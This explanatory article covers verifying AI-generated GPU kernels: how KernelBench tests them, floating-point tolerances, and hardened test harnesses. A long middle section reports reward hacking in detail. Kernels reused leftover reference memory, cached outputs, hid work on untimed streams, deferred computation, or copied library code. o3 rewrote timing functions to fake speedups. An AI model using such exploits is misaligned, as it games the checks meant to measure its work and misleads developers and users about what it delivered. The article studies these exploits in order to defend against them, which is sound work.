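# Verifying the correctness of AI-generated high-performance numerical kernels

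## What a kernel is and how generated kernels are tested

A GPU kernel is a program that runs one numerical operation, or several fused into one, in parallel on a graphics processing unit (GPU) or a similar chip. Neural networks consist almost entirely of such operations, including matrix multiplication, softmax (which turns a row of scores into probabilities), and normalization (which rescales a row of numbers). Training or running a model means launching kernels one after another, so their speed determines much of the cost. Language models now write kernels too, and their developers report large speedups. But a faster kernel is of little use if its results are wrong, and checking them takes some care because two correct kernels seldom agree to the last digit.

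### What makes a kernel fast

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once. In a kernel that adds two vectors, each thread handles one element. It computes its position in the array, reads one number from each vector, adds them and writes the result. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses this kernel as the worked example in its prompt to language models.

The addition itself takes almost no time. A GPU has a small amount of fast memory close to its arithmetic units and a large amount of slow memory further away, and simple operations spend most of their time moving numbers between the two. Fusion reduces this movement by combining several operations into one kernel. GELU, for example, is a smooth function that many networks apply to every element of an array. PyTorch, the Python library that supplies the baseline in most of this work, runs one common version of GELU as seven separate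 kernels, each of which reads the array from slow memory and writes it back. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a single kernel that reads each number once, performs all seven steps on it and writes the result. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kernel ran 8.5 times as fast as the PyTorch version, with about half the peak memory.

Reordering the work also makes kernels faster. A plain loop sums a million numbers one at a time, and each addition can start only after the previous one finishes. In a GPU kernel, many threads each sum part of the array at the same time, and the kernel then combines the partial sums in a tree. Matrix multiplication is faster with tiling, where the kernel loads small square blocks into fast memory and uses each number many times before loading the next block. Both techniques change the order of the additions without changing the mathematics.

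Few people can write such code, and the work is slow. Five years passed between the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and FlashAttention, the kernel that made its central operation efficient. Adapting FlashAttention to NVIDIA's Hopper chips took two years from the chips' release, according to Ouyang and colleagues. Training data is also scarce. CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programming, makes up 0.073% of The Stack, a widely used collection of open-source code. But the task suits automation because a computer can compile a kernel, run it, time it, and compare its output with that of a trusted version.

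Models have quickly become better at writing kernels. In February 2025, the best models in Ouyang and colleagues' tests beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks on average. Letting DeepSeek-R1 see compiler errors and timings over ten rounds raised the share of middle-difficulty tasks on which it beat PyTorch from 36% to 72%. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested seven models with five attempts per task and a stricter check. GPT-5.5 produced at least one correct kernel for 96% to 99% of the tasks at each difficulty level. Its kernels beat a faster PyTorch baseline on 52%, 65% and 32% of the tasks at the three levels.

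### The KernelBench protocol

Most of these figures come from KernelBench or a descendant of it. KernelBench contains 250 tasks at three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a convolution or a matrix product. Level 2 has 100 sequences of operations that a good kernel would fuse, and Level 3 has 50 whole network architectures.

A task is a short PyTorch file. A class named Model performs the computation, and two other functions fix the shapes of the inputs and fill them with random values. One Level 1 task multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix, so each output element is a sum of 131,072 products. The language model receives the file and returns a class named ModelNew that should perform the same computation faster. It can replace some or all of the operations. The PyTorch version is the reference, whose output defines what is correct, and the generated kernel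 is the candidate.

A program called the harness then compiles the candidate, runs it and the reference on the same random inputs, and compares their outputs. This method is known as differential testing. KernelBench draws five sets of inputs, all in the one shape the task prescribes, and the candidate has to match the reference on all five. The test inputs and the comparison rule together form the checker.

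Ouyang and colleagues used random testing because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent. To check whether five trials were enough, they tested 100 generated kernels with both 5 and 100 trials. Fifty kernels passed every trial under both counts, 19 returned wrong values in every trial, and the remaining 31 had wrong output shapes, crashed or failed to compile. No kernel was right on some inputs and wrong on others, which justifies stopping at five inputs of the same kind. Since all hundred trials used one shape and one source of random numbers, the experiment doesn't show how the kernels would behave on other kinds of input.

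The shape was fixed deliberately, because a kernel specialized for one size is often faster than a general one. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* announcement gives cheap, specialized kernels as the aim. Zhang and colleagues kept shapes fixed for the same reason. They describe a GPT-5.5 kernel that ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, partly because it hard-coded the number of channels as 64. For input values, the examples in the original paper draw from a normal distribution, so about half are negative, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe a standard test that draws uniformly between 0 and 1 and never produces a negative input.

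After checking correctness, the harness runs each version three times to warm up, then times 100 runs and takes the mean. The speedup is the reference's mean time divided by the candidate's. In the first release, dozens of tasks finished within microseconds, so the fixed time needed to launch a kernel could far exceed the computation time. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* enlarged these tasks so that they took 1 to 15 milliseconds on an H100 GPU. The task for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

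A single metric, fast_p, combines the two results. For N tasks and a speed threshold p,

fast_p = (number of tasks whose candidate is correct and has a speedup greater than p) / N.

If 60 of 100 candidates pass the check and 25 of those also run faster than PyTorch, fast_0 is 0.60 and fast_1 is 0.25. So fast_0 is the correctness rate. A wrong kernel that passes the check still counts in fast_0, and if skipping work makes it fast, it also counts at the higher thresholds.

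The version of *KernelBench* in Inspect Evals, the UK government's open-source collection of AI tests, still uses this protocol, with defaults of five correctness trials and 100 timing runs. Sarkar's *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) finds that every published benchmark in the family uses this type of comparison, with fixed shapes and a small sample.

### The comparison rule

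The comparison itself is one call to a PyTorch function, torch.allclose. It accepts the candidate's output if every element satisfies

|candidate − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|.

The two constants set the tolerance. The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed allowance, and the relative tolerance, rtol, adds an allowance that grows with the size of the output. According to PyTorch's documentation for *torch.allclose*, the relative allowance scales with the function's second argument, so the formula above holds when the reference comes second. *MKEvolve* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for generating kernels, writes KernelBench's call in that order. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) writes it with the candidate second, which makes the allowance slightly larger when the candidate's outputs are larger. At an rtol of 0.01, the difference is about one percent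 of the allowance and hardly matters. By default, the function treats "not a number" (NaN), the result of invalid arithmetic such as 0/0, as unequal to everything, including itself.

If the absolute and relative tolerances are both 0.01, the test accepts any output from 98.99 to 101.01 for a reference value of 100, a margin of about one percent. For a reference value of 0.001, it accepts anything from roughly −0.009 to 0.011, which includes zero, values of the wrong sign and values ten times too large. The absolute tolerance accounts for nearly all of the allowed error when outputs are small, so a softmax kernel that returns only zeros can pass.

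The constants have also changed between versions of the benchmark, so a pass rate means little without them. The Stanford lab's original announcement set both to 1e-2 (0.01) and called this "a generous threshold", meant to allow for changes in precision and different algorithms. Du and colleagues use that value for the official check. Zhang and colleagues give 1e-4 as KernelBench's default for fp32, the standard 32-bit number format, but use 1e-3 themselves because they consider 1e-4 too strict for kernels that add numbers in a different order. GPT-5.5's correctness on Level 1 is 99% at 1e-3 and 83% at 1e-4.

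### Number formats and rounding

Tests need a tolerance because computers store real numbers with a limited number of digits. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a significand that holds its leading binary digits. If the significand has p bits, storing a real number means rounding it to the nearest value that p bits can express. The unit roundoff, u = 2^-p, is the largest relative error that one such rounding can cause, provided the number is neither too large nor too close to zero for the format.

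| Format | Significand bits (p) | Unit roundoff (u) | Approximate value | Usual role in kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 24 | 2^-24 | 0.00000006 | running totals, row statistics |
| TF32 | 11 | 2^-11 | 0.0005 | inputs of fast fp32 matrix products |
| fp16 | 11 | 2^-11 | 0.0005 | activations and weights |
| bf16 | 8 | 2^-8 | 0.004 | activations and weights |
| FP8 E4M3 | 4 | 2^-4 | 0.06 | matrix-product inputs, gradients |
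| FP8 E5M2 | 3 | 2^-3 | 0.125 | matrix-product inputs, gradients |

Of the two 16-bit formats, bf16 covers nearly the same range as fp32 with few digits, while fp16 keeps more digits but cannot hold values above 65,504. In TF32 mode, arrays are still stored in fp32, but the GPU's matrix units, called tensor cores, use only part of each input. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) notes, they read the first 10 mantissa bits. The table's value for TF32 assumes rounding to nearest; if the hardware drops the remaining bits instead, the largest error doubles to 2^-10.

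KernelBench's original tolerance is wide compared with these numbers. An rtol of 1e-2 is about 168,000 times the unit roundoff of fp32 and more than twice that of bf16. PyTorch's own testing function, assert_close, varies its default rtol with the format, and these defaults are meant to allow only for rounding error. The blogger drisspg (2025) lists them as 1.3e-6 for fp32, 1e-3 for fp16 and 1.6e-2 for bf16, or about 22, 2 and 4 times the unit roundoff of each format.

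### Why correct kernels disagree

Rounding happens after every operation, so the order of the operations affects the result. For example, fp16 has 11 significand bits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2048 but only the even ones between 2048 and 4096. If a kernel adds 2048, 1 and 1 from left to right, the first sum, 2049, lies exactly halfway between 2048 and 2050. Under the standard rule, ties round to the neighbor whose last significand bit is zero, which is 2048. The second addition rounds the same way, so the total is 2048. If the kernel adds the two ones first, it gets 2 and then 2050, which is the exact answer.

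Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). Rounding errors can also accumulate. For example, an fp16 running total that counts up by ones stops increasing at 2048. Kernels with 16-bit inputs therefore usually keep the running total, or accumulator, in fp32, where this happens only at 16,777,216.

A kernel that sums in a tree and a kernel that sums in a loop can both be correct and still return different bits. PyTorch does not guarantee bitwise identical results across its releases, between a CPU and a GPU given the same inputs, or even between the first matrix product in a batch and the same product computed alone. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) defines a correct kernel in a way that allows such differences. The specification fixes which values the kernel must round and to which format, but leaves open the order of every sum and its division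 into tiles, so Shi concludes that bit-exact testing is impossible.

The differences between correct results depend on the operation and the number format. *MKEvolve* reports the largest absolute differences between the outputs of correct GPU kernels and an fp32 calculation on a CPU. These ranged from about 4e-9 for softmax to 1e-3 for two-dimensional convolution in fp32, and from 3e-5 for softmax to 0.5 for matrix multiplication in bf16. An absolute tolerance loose enough to accept the bf16 matrix multiplication result would be useless for softmax, whose outputs never exceed 1.

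### What now depends on the verdict

When engineers used such comparisons to check their own kernels, a lax one did limited harm because they were trying to write correct code. Du and colleagues point out that the results are now also used to rank models publicly and to decide which generated kernels go on to production experiments. They also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts and shifts toward those that scored well. *CUDA-L2* (2025), for instance, used reinforcement learning to produce matrix-multiplication kernels that run faster than those in NVIDIA's own library. A model trained this way gets better at passing the checker, so it can also learn to write incorrect kernels that the checker accepts. Reported results may not be checked by anyone else. The *KernelBench* team warns in its code repository's README that it does not review or validate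 the results people report with the benchmark.

A wrong kernel can pass the test in three ways. One is numerical error, where a bug or an unstable formula produces wrong values that stay within the tolerance on the inputs the test draws. When Du and colleagues planted faults in correct kernels, the official check missed 16.9% of the faults that some valid input could expose.

A kernel takes a precision shortcut when it computes in a lower-precision format than the task specifies in order to run faster. A candidate for an fp32 task might convert its inputs to bf16, which tensor cores multiply much faster. One rounding to bf16 changes a value by at most 0.4%, too little to fail a test with a tolerance of 1e-2.

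Harness exploitation is a kind of reward hacking that means scoring well through a flaw in the harness without doing the required computation. The evaluation organization METR found a case, in which one result was far too fast, while using KernelBench to measure how well models write kernels. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) explains that the candidate had probably allocated memory without writing to it, and had received the block where the reference had just left the correct answer.

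## Speedups that came from code that did not do the work

Some of the largest speedups that developers have reported for generated kernels came from exploiting the test harness. Some kernels computed nothing and passed because the right answer was already in memory. Others did the work outside the interval that the harness timed. Still others called an existing library routine but were counted as new kernels.

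### The AI CUDA Engineer

On February 20, 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI published a system called the AI CUDA Engineer. The company claimed "speedups as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025). *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) explains that language models translate a PyTorch operation into a working CUDA kernel, and an evolutionary search then looks for faster versions. In each round the models generate four new kernels, and a harness tests and times them. The next prompt includes up to five kernels that passed, ordered from slowest to fastest.

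The paper reported speedups of 50x or more on a few operations, such as fused 3D convolutions, but the median speedup over all 250 KernelBench tasks was 1.34x. The system's kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 of those tasks.

Sakana also released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified. Halfacree (2025) reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that outsiders who ran them failed to confirm the speedups. The online notes page *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces a passage in which Sakana thanks the user main_horse for helping to identify the problem. By February 24, the company had admitted that some kernels had escaped the correctness check through a flaw in how its test program handled memory. In the same statement, it mentioned other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, apologized, and promised revised results.

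Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab lists an exploit of this type in the notes to KernelBench v0.1, and METR had probably run into the same one. The candidate kernel writes nothing, but it passes because PyTorch reuses freed memory without clearing it, so the kernel's output buffer still holds the reference's answer. If the kernel ran before the reference, it would return whatever was already in that memory and would almost certainly fail.

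Before the launch, Sakana had already thrown out some early results because the system was reusing output from an earlier PyTorch run, according to Halfacree's original article, which was written before the company's admission. The published kernels had therefore passed at least one round of screening for this sort of fault.

Sakana CEO David Ha, citing preliminary results, put the real gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which relays a Nikkei Asia story. That means kernels 1.1 to 2 times as fast as before, a range that includes the original paper's median. In the revised work, published that September as *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a reworked system on the 200 tasks of KernelBench's first two levels and measured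 an average speedup of 3.13x. They traced much of this to loopholes, including false speedups of 50x to 120x. Without the tasks they considered contaminated, the average was 1.49x.

One kernel with a false 120x speedup adds about 0.6 to an average over 200 tasks but barely changes the median. Lange, Sun and their coauthors removed whole tasks, so the 1.49x figure excludes any genuine speedups on those tasks along with the false ones.

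Some very large speedups are real. KernelBench's reference for multiplication by a diagonal matrix performs a full matrix multiplication, in which most of the multiplications are by zero. For a diagonal matrix with N rows and a second matrix with M columns, that takes on the order of N²M multiplications, while scaling each row of the second matrix by one number takes only NM. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 64x speedup from this shortcut. Sakana's result on the same task, which Halfacree gives as about 57x, looks suspicious but may well be genuine too.

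Researchers still use Sakana's kernels as a point of comparison, so they have to screen them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports that the archive contains about 30,000 kernels and compares its own results with it on 59 tasks. For each task, a review starts with the fastest kernel that the archive lists as correct. If that kernel games the benchmark or consists only of PyTorch calls, the review moves on to the next fastest, until it accepts one or none are left.

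### Answers without the computation

Besides reusing memory, a kernel can pass without computing the answer by returning cached results. CUDA-L1 trains a language model by reinforcement learning, with the measured speedup as the reward. In early training runs, Li and colleagues found kernels that stored their results and looked them up by the memory address of the input. When a new input occupied an old address, the kernel returned the old output.

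A kernel that returns stale output should fail, since the new input has a different correct answer. Li and colleagues explain that a few such kernels passed because every element of the stale output fell within the tolerance. This can happen when a task's outputs hardly depend on its inputs, as was true of a number of KernelBench tasks. METR filtered out 43 tasks from the original benchmark, including some whose outputs barely changed between random seeds and some whose outputs were smaller than about 0.01. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab later repaired or replaced many of these.

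One of the repaired tasks averaged a whole row down to a single number and then took the softmax. The softmax of one number is always 1, so a kernel that fills its output with ones returns the right answer for every finite input without doing the computation. The fault lies with the task. A stale cached result, by contrast, is right only for the input that produced it.

Li and colleagues also found generated code that reduced a task's parameters, such as the batch size or the dimensions of a layer. This code solved a smaller problem than PyTorch did, and the harness reported the resulting difference in runtime as a speedup.

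### Work outside the timed interval

The most widespread exploit in CUDA-L1's early training targeted how KernelBench timed the kernels and left their arithmetic unchanged. A CUDA stream is a queue of GPU work. Operations within one stream run in order, while separate streams can run independently. KernelBench's harness placed one time marker in the main stream before calling the candidate and another afterwards, and took the interval between them as the running time.

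Training produced kernels that created a second stream and ran their work on it. The main stream had little or no work between the two timing markers, so the GPU reached the end marker while the calculation was still running. The harness then waited for the whole GPU to finish, and by then the output was complete and correct. In Li and colleagues' initial implementation, 82 of 250 generated kernels (32.8%) did this, and the measured average speedup over the benchmark was 18x. CUDA-L1's final average speedup is 3.12x and its median is 1.42x, with a harness that waits for every stream before stopping the clock and with other safeguards in training.

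More test inputs would not have exposed these kernels. Li and colleagues compare outputs on 1,000 random inputs, while KernelBench uses five, but a kernel that finishes after the timer stops can still give the correct output on all 1,000.

Users on GitHub spotted another way to move work outside the timed period, known as lazy evaluation. In Li and colleagues' example, a candidate for matrix multiplication returned an object that had the shape of a matrix but contained only the two inputs and instructions for multiplying them. The harness then stopped timing. When torch.allclose read the values to compare them, the object did the multiplication by calling PyTorch's own routine. The comparison succeeded, and the measured time covered little more than creating the object.

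A model that can modify the test harness can fake a speedup by changing how the run is timed. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) summarizes tests that METR ran on early versions of both models. One test came from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that METR presents in its *AI R&D Evaluation Report*. The task was to speed up a particular GPU operation. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function, for example by replacing the timing calls with versions that recorded a minimal running time. Across all of METR's tasks, the rate of attempted reward hacking was roughly 1%, so it was far more common on the kernel task than on most others. METR scored the successful hacks as zero when it estimated o3's abilities.

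### Library calls that count as new kernels

The remaining entries in the KernelBench team's list describe two kinds of candidates. Some contain no CUDA and instead call a PyTorch operator or a routine from cuBLAS, NVIDIA's linear-algebra library. Others include a CUDA kernel that the program never calls, while a library call or a simple implementation produces the output. Both kinds pass the correctness check, since the library's results are usually correct.

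Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, saw how training reinforces such candidates. Kevin-32B is a language model that they trained by reinforcement learning to write CUDA kernels. A kernel that fails the check scores zero. One that passes scores

S = 0.3 + (PyTorch's running time) / (kernel's running time).

A copy of the PyTorch reference runs as fast as the reference, so it scores about 1.3. A genuine kernel that is correct but runs at half PyTorch's speed scores 0.8, and a genuine kernel with one wrong index scores 0.

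In early experiments with a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the generated programs often copied the reference. Some inherited its method unchanged, and others wrapped it in error-handling code. The model could rarely write a correct kernel, so these were probably the only responses that earned any reward.

The training algorithm made this worse. It samples 16 responses to each task, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one response copies the reference and the other 15 are genuine attempts that fail, the copy gets about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26, so the next update pushes the model strongly toward copying. Because of the division by the standard deviation, a lone copy that scored 0.1 would get the same +3.9.

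Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger starting model, QwQ-32B, which could more often earn rewards legitimately, but it still used a partial version of the same trick. On tasks meant to reward fusion, it wrote kernels for operations that take little compute, such as ReLU, and left the convolution, where most of the possible speedup was, to PyTorch. The researchers then gave a score of zero to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators. The final model's mean speedup was 1.10x, measured on the fastest correct kernel from 16 parallel attempts at each task.

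Exploiting loopholes can distort a ranking. When Lange, Sun and their coauthors compared Sakana's reworked search with Kevin-32B on KernelBench, most of the search's large apparent lead came from loopholes. A reader who saw only the two averages would have concluded that the search wrote much better kernels.

### Accidents, selection and intent

Some of these failures can happen without the intent that the words "cheating" and "hacking" suggest. The GPU startup Wafer describes a kernel that used more shared memory, the small fast memory that a group of threads has in common, than the hardware allowed. Version 6.4 of ROCm, AMD's GPU software, let it run, and the kernel read whatever lay beyond the limit. Wafer caught the error by running the kernel again and getting different output. A kernel can also pass a test by accident because of memory reuse. If it fails to launch and nothing reports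 the error, its output array keeps its old contents, which may be the reference's answer.

A kernel that writes no output is wrong whether a model left out the calculation deliberately or miscounted its threads. But selecting for speed makes even accidental fakes more likely to be chosen. Suppose 1% of the candidates for some task are accidental fakes that appear extremely fast. A developer who generates one candidate has a 1% chance of getting a fake. A search that generates 100 and keeps the fastest has a 63% chance of including at least one. If it does, it will probably keep a fake. Reinforcement learning also makes similar code more likely in the next batch. Search and reinforcement learning can both favor fakes even if the model doesn't understand what it is exploiting.

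The o3 runs are harder to explain as accidents. Replacing a timing function so that it records a small number would not plausibly make a GPU operation faster, yet the model did this or something like it in about a fifth of its runs. Whether that counts as intent depends partly on how the word is defined. It is more useful for a test designer to know whether the code is likely to change in response to the test. An accidental fault stays fixed once repaired, but the KernelBench team reports that under continued optimization, new exploits appear after each repair and are often harder to detect.

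Judging purpose from code also takes a lot of work. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* examines solutions to general software-optimization tasks, not just GPU ones. It asks GPT-5 several times whether a solution is a reward hack and takes the majority verdict, after tuning the procedure on hundreds of hand-checked cases. On average, it classified 30% of a model's solutions as hacks. Correctness tests caught many of them, but not all.

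### Wrong code and wrong timing

These exploits would have very different consequences if someone put the kernel into a real program.

| Exploit | Where it appeared | Output in ordinary use | Actual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output array never written | KernelBench v0.1 list | Wrong | Nothing to measure |
| Old result returned for a new input | CUDA-L1 | Wrong | Nothing to measure |
| Task parameters reduced | CUDA-L1 | Answer to a smaller problem | Unknown for the full problem |
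| Work in an extra stream | CUDA-L1, KernelBench v0.1 list | Right only if the program waits for it | Lower than reported |
| Work postponed until the output is read | CUDA-L1 | Right | Lower than reported |
| Timing function replaced | o3 on RE-Bench | Right or wrong | Unknown |
| Reference copied or library called | Kevin, KernelBench v0.1 list | Right | About that of the library |

A copied reference mainly damages benchmarks and training runs, where it counts as evidence that a model can write kernels. For a user, the only harm is wasted effort, since the code returns the same result as PyTorch in about the same time. Lazy evaluation also gives correct results, but the program does the calculation later, when the next operation uses the values.

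Running work on extra streams can produce wrong numbers as well as misleadingly short times. In a neural network, the next operation normally goes into the main stream and relies on the order of that queue to ensure that its input is ready. The exploit gives a short time because the main stream does not wait for the extra one. The next operation can therefore start before the kernel has finished and read an incomplete array. KernelBench's harness never ran a next operation. It waited for the whole GPU to finish, so the correctness check did not detect the missing synchronization.

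## Building a test harness the tested code cannot influence

Most of these exploits worked because the candidate shared a process, a block of memory or a clock with the code that tested it. A harness can separate the two, but it has to do so at every step of the run, and some safeguards also reject or slow down legitimate kernels. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more thorough attempts. NVIDIA's benchmark of the same name has 235 problems extracted from 124 AI models and runs on the company's B200 GPU. When AI agents wrote kernels for it, the harness and a language model that read the code flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, for gaming the test.

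### Checking the output

A sound harness runs each candidate in a new process. Python code can replace almost any function or object in its own process, so a candidate that shares a process with later tests can falsify their results as well as its own. SOL-ExecBench gives every submission its own process and stops it after 300 seconds in case the kernel hangs. The timing code still runs inside that process, so the harness compares the memory addresses of the critical timing functions before and after the run. A changed address means the candidate has replaced a function.

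The reference also needs its own process, because a candidate that shares one with it can raise its measured speedup by making the reference slower. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack of this type on KernelBench with a measured speedup of 93,862x. Lin and colleagues prepare the reference's outputs and timings separately, then pass them to the candidate's process.

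Running the reference elsewhere also keeps the right answer out of memory that the candidate might receive. Some of Sakana's kernels probably passed because they received such memory. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes isolating the reference output for this reason. Even a kernel that writes nearly all of its output can benefit from leftover memory, because the elements it doesn't write can keep the correct values from the old array.

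Isolation removes the leftover answer, but the output array still contains whatever was in memory before. If those values are zeros and the correct values are close to zero, a kernel that skips the end of the array can still pass. The harness can prevent this by filling the array with a marker value before each call. If the marker is NaN, a single unwritten element makes a floating-point output fail the comparison. Integer arrays have no NaN, so they need a value that the operation cannot produce. After the run, SOL-ExecBench rejects outputs with unexpected non-finite values. It also rejects all-zero outputs unless the reference's output is trivial too.

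Each call also gets a fresh copy of the inputs, so that a kernel that overwrites them cannot affect the next run. The copy needs a new address because the cached results in CUDA-L1 relied on addresses being reused. SOL-ExecBench shifts the inputs by 256 bytes within a preallocated buffer at every timed run. A kernel can still recognize a repeated input by its values, which copying does not change. Lin and colleagues rely on the language model that reads the code to catch this.

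Running several correctness trials, each with new random values, catches kernels that compute an answer once and skip the work afterwards. The random seeds should be unpredictable, or the candidate could generate the same inputs in advance and prepare the answers. In each trial, the harness must also check that it has received actual numbers. SOL-ExecBench accepts only PyTorch's basic tensor type and rejects every variant of it, which rules out objects that postpone the calculation until the comparison.

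### Timing all of the work

The timer should stop only when every stream has finished. METR could not enforce this in its early tests, so it dropped 17 solutions that used streams. SOL-ExecBench waits for the whole GPU to finish and bans additional streams. It also counts the threads in the process, because a background thread can keep working after the main one has returned.

Caching can make a kernel's measured time too short even when the kernel isn't exploiting the harness. A GPU keeps recently used data in its L2 cache, which is much faster than its main memory. SOL-ExecBench times 50 runs in each of three trials, and without precautions every run after the first could read some of its inputs from the cache. The harness therefore overwrites a 256 MB buffer with zeros before each timed run to push the old data out. It must do this after copying the inputs, because copying leaves part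 of them in the cache.

GPUs also change their clock speed with temperature and power draw, so the same kernel may run faster on a cool chip. NVIDIA's harness locks the B200 at 1,500 MHz and runs one benchmark at a time on each GPU. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which tests kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips, runs a heavy matrix multiplication to bring the chip to its sustained top speed before measuring. Without such steps, a search over many candidates would favor whichever kernel ran under the best conditions.

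The last step is to check the output again after timing. Lin and colleagues describe a submission that recorded its GPU work during the first call and replayed the recording afterwards. The first call did the calculation and filled the output buffer, so the kernel passed the correctness check. But the recording was empty, and each timed replay took almost no time. To catch this, the harness would have had to change the input values or restore the marker value before the timed replays, and then check the output again, because the buffer still held the right answer from the first call.

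CANN Bench has an optional check that fails a kernel for returning its earlier output. After a candidate passes, the evaluator draws new inputs, perturbs every floating-point array by 0.01, and runs both versions again. The default leaderboard run does not use this check.

### What the safeguards catch and what they cost

Lin and colleagues sort the exploits into three families: concurrency, state caching and environment manipulation. The table gives the most common types.

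| Family | What the submission did | Main defense | Flagged submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrency | Ran work on an untimed stream | Ban on extra streams | 100 |
| State caching | Stored a result and returned it during timing | New input addresses, review by a language model | 67 |
| Environment manipulation | Replaced a timing function | Comparison of function addresses | 134 |
| Environment manipulation | Computed in lower precision than the task asked for | Tighter tolerances | 259 |

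These figures count detections. They leave out exploits that nobody noticed and include any honest kernels that the safeguards flagged by mistake.

The ban on streams also affects legitimate code, such as a kernel that runs two independent calculations side by side. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that without streams a submission may be unable to reproduce the optimized baseline it competes against. They accept this because the large kernels in language models usually gain little from multiple streams. The harness also uses PyTorch's memory allocator, which can hold on to freed memory, so kernels written outside PyTorch are at a disadvantage on tasks that fill more than half of the GPU's memory. Clearing the cache can make a kernel look slower than it would be in a real network, where the previous operation has often just written the kernel's input to the cache.

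Safeguards against cheating can also block honest kernels. Zhong and colleagues had one language model attack KernelBench's harness while another patched each hole. On a single matrix-multiplication task, the success rate of attacks based on publicly known exploits fell from 62% to 0%, but the final harness also rejected every honest kernel. After each patch, the researchers had checked only that the PyTorch reference still passed. The reference does not load custom CUDA code, so it kept passing after a patch blocked the standard way of loading such code. Relaxing two safeguards, including the strictest form of process isolation, let 92% to 98% of the honest kernels through, about as many as before the patches, and the known attacks still failed. Anyone who changes a harness therefore needs to test it with a varied set of honest kernels as well as a set of exploits.

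The 0% applies only to the attacks they tried, and the attacking model was still finding new exploits when the experiment ended after 14 rounds. Gao and colleagues address this problem with a general rule that a kernel earns credit for speed only if the evaluator can attribute the measured work to the submitted code running on the target chip. This excludes library calls and work moved to the CPU, whichever trick the code uses. They also keep 80 of each operation's 100 test cases secret and can set up the test machine so that a submission cannot silently call Huawei's own version of the same kernel.

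Other developers do much less. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) compares kernel-writing systems as of November 2026 and lists one, KernelFalcon, that relies on a test harness written by a language model. A model that misreads the task can then make the same mistake in the kernel and in its test.

### The speed-of-light bound

Some reported times are physically impossible. A GPU has a maximum rate of arithmetic and a maximum rate of data transfer, which together set a minimum running time for a task:

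T = max(FLOPs / throughput, bytes / bandwidth).

FLOPs are the floating-point operations the task requires, and bytes are the data that must move between the chip and its main memory. The formula takes the larger of the two times because a GPU can calculate and transfer data at the same time. Engineers call the result the speed-of-light bound.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices in bf16 on an H100. The product takes about 2 × 4096³, or 137 billion, operations, which need about 0.14 milliseconds at the chip's peak of 990 trillion operations per second. The kernel also has to read two matrices and write one. At two bytes per element, that is about 100 million bytes, which take 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second. The minimum runtime is the larger of the two times, 0.14 milliseconds. A kernel reported at 0.05 milliseconds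 would have had to run the chip at almost three times its peak.

SOL-ExecBench calculates a bound for each problem with a tool called SOLAR. It traces the PyTorch reference, counts the operations, and counts the bytes that a fully fused kernel would have to move. The bound then enters the score:

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL)).

Here T_k is the candidate's time, T_b is the time of an optimized baseline, and T_SOL is the bound. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. If a time falls below the bound, Lin and colleagues review both the kernel and the bound.

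They don't reject such kernels automatically because the bound may be wrong. SOLAR derives it only from the arrays' shapes, so it cannot account for shortcuts that depend on their values. For KernelBench's diagonal-matrix task at the size above, the reference's operation count would give a bound of 0.14 milliseconds. A correct kernel can just scale the rows, which requires reading one matrix and writing another. This takes about 0.02 milliseconds, seven times faster than the supposed limit. A kernel that uses a lower-precision format can also beat the bound, and the review then has to determine whether the task permits that format.

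Many false results stay above the bound. If a correct kernel takes 0.30 milliseconds for the matrix product, one that skips half the work takes about 0.15 milliseconds and is not flagged. Runtimes are often far above the bound. Lin and colleagues found kernels that ran ten times as fast as PyTorch and still took more than ten times as long as the bound.

### Programs and models that read the code

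Library calls can produce correct output in a plausible time, so harnesses also inspect the source code. The static checker in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* parses each candidate before compilation and rejects it if it contains no CUDA kernel, leaves every operation to a library, or modifies the timing or evaluation code. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a reachability check, which catches kernels that the program defines but can never execute.

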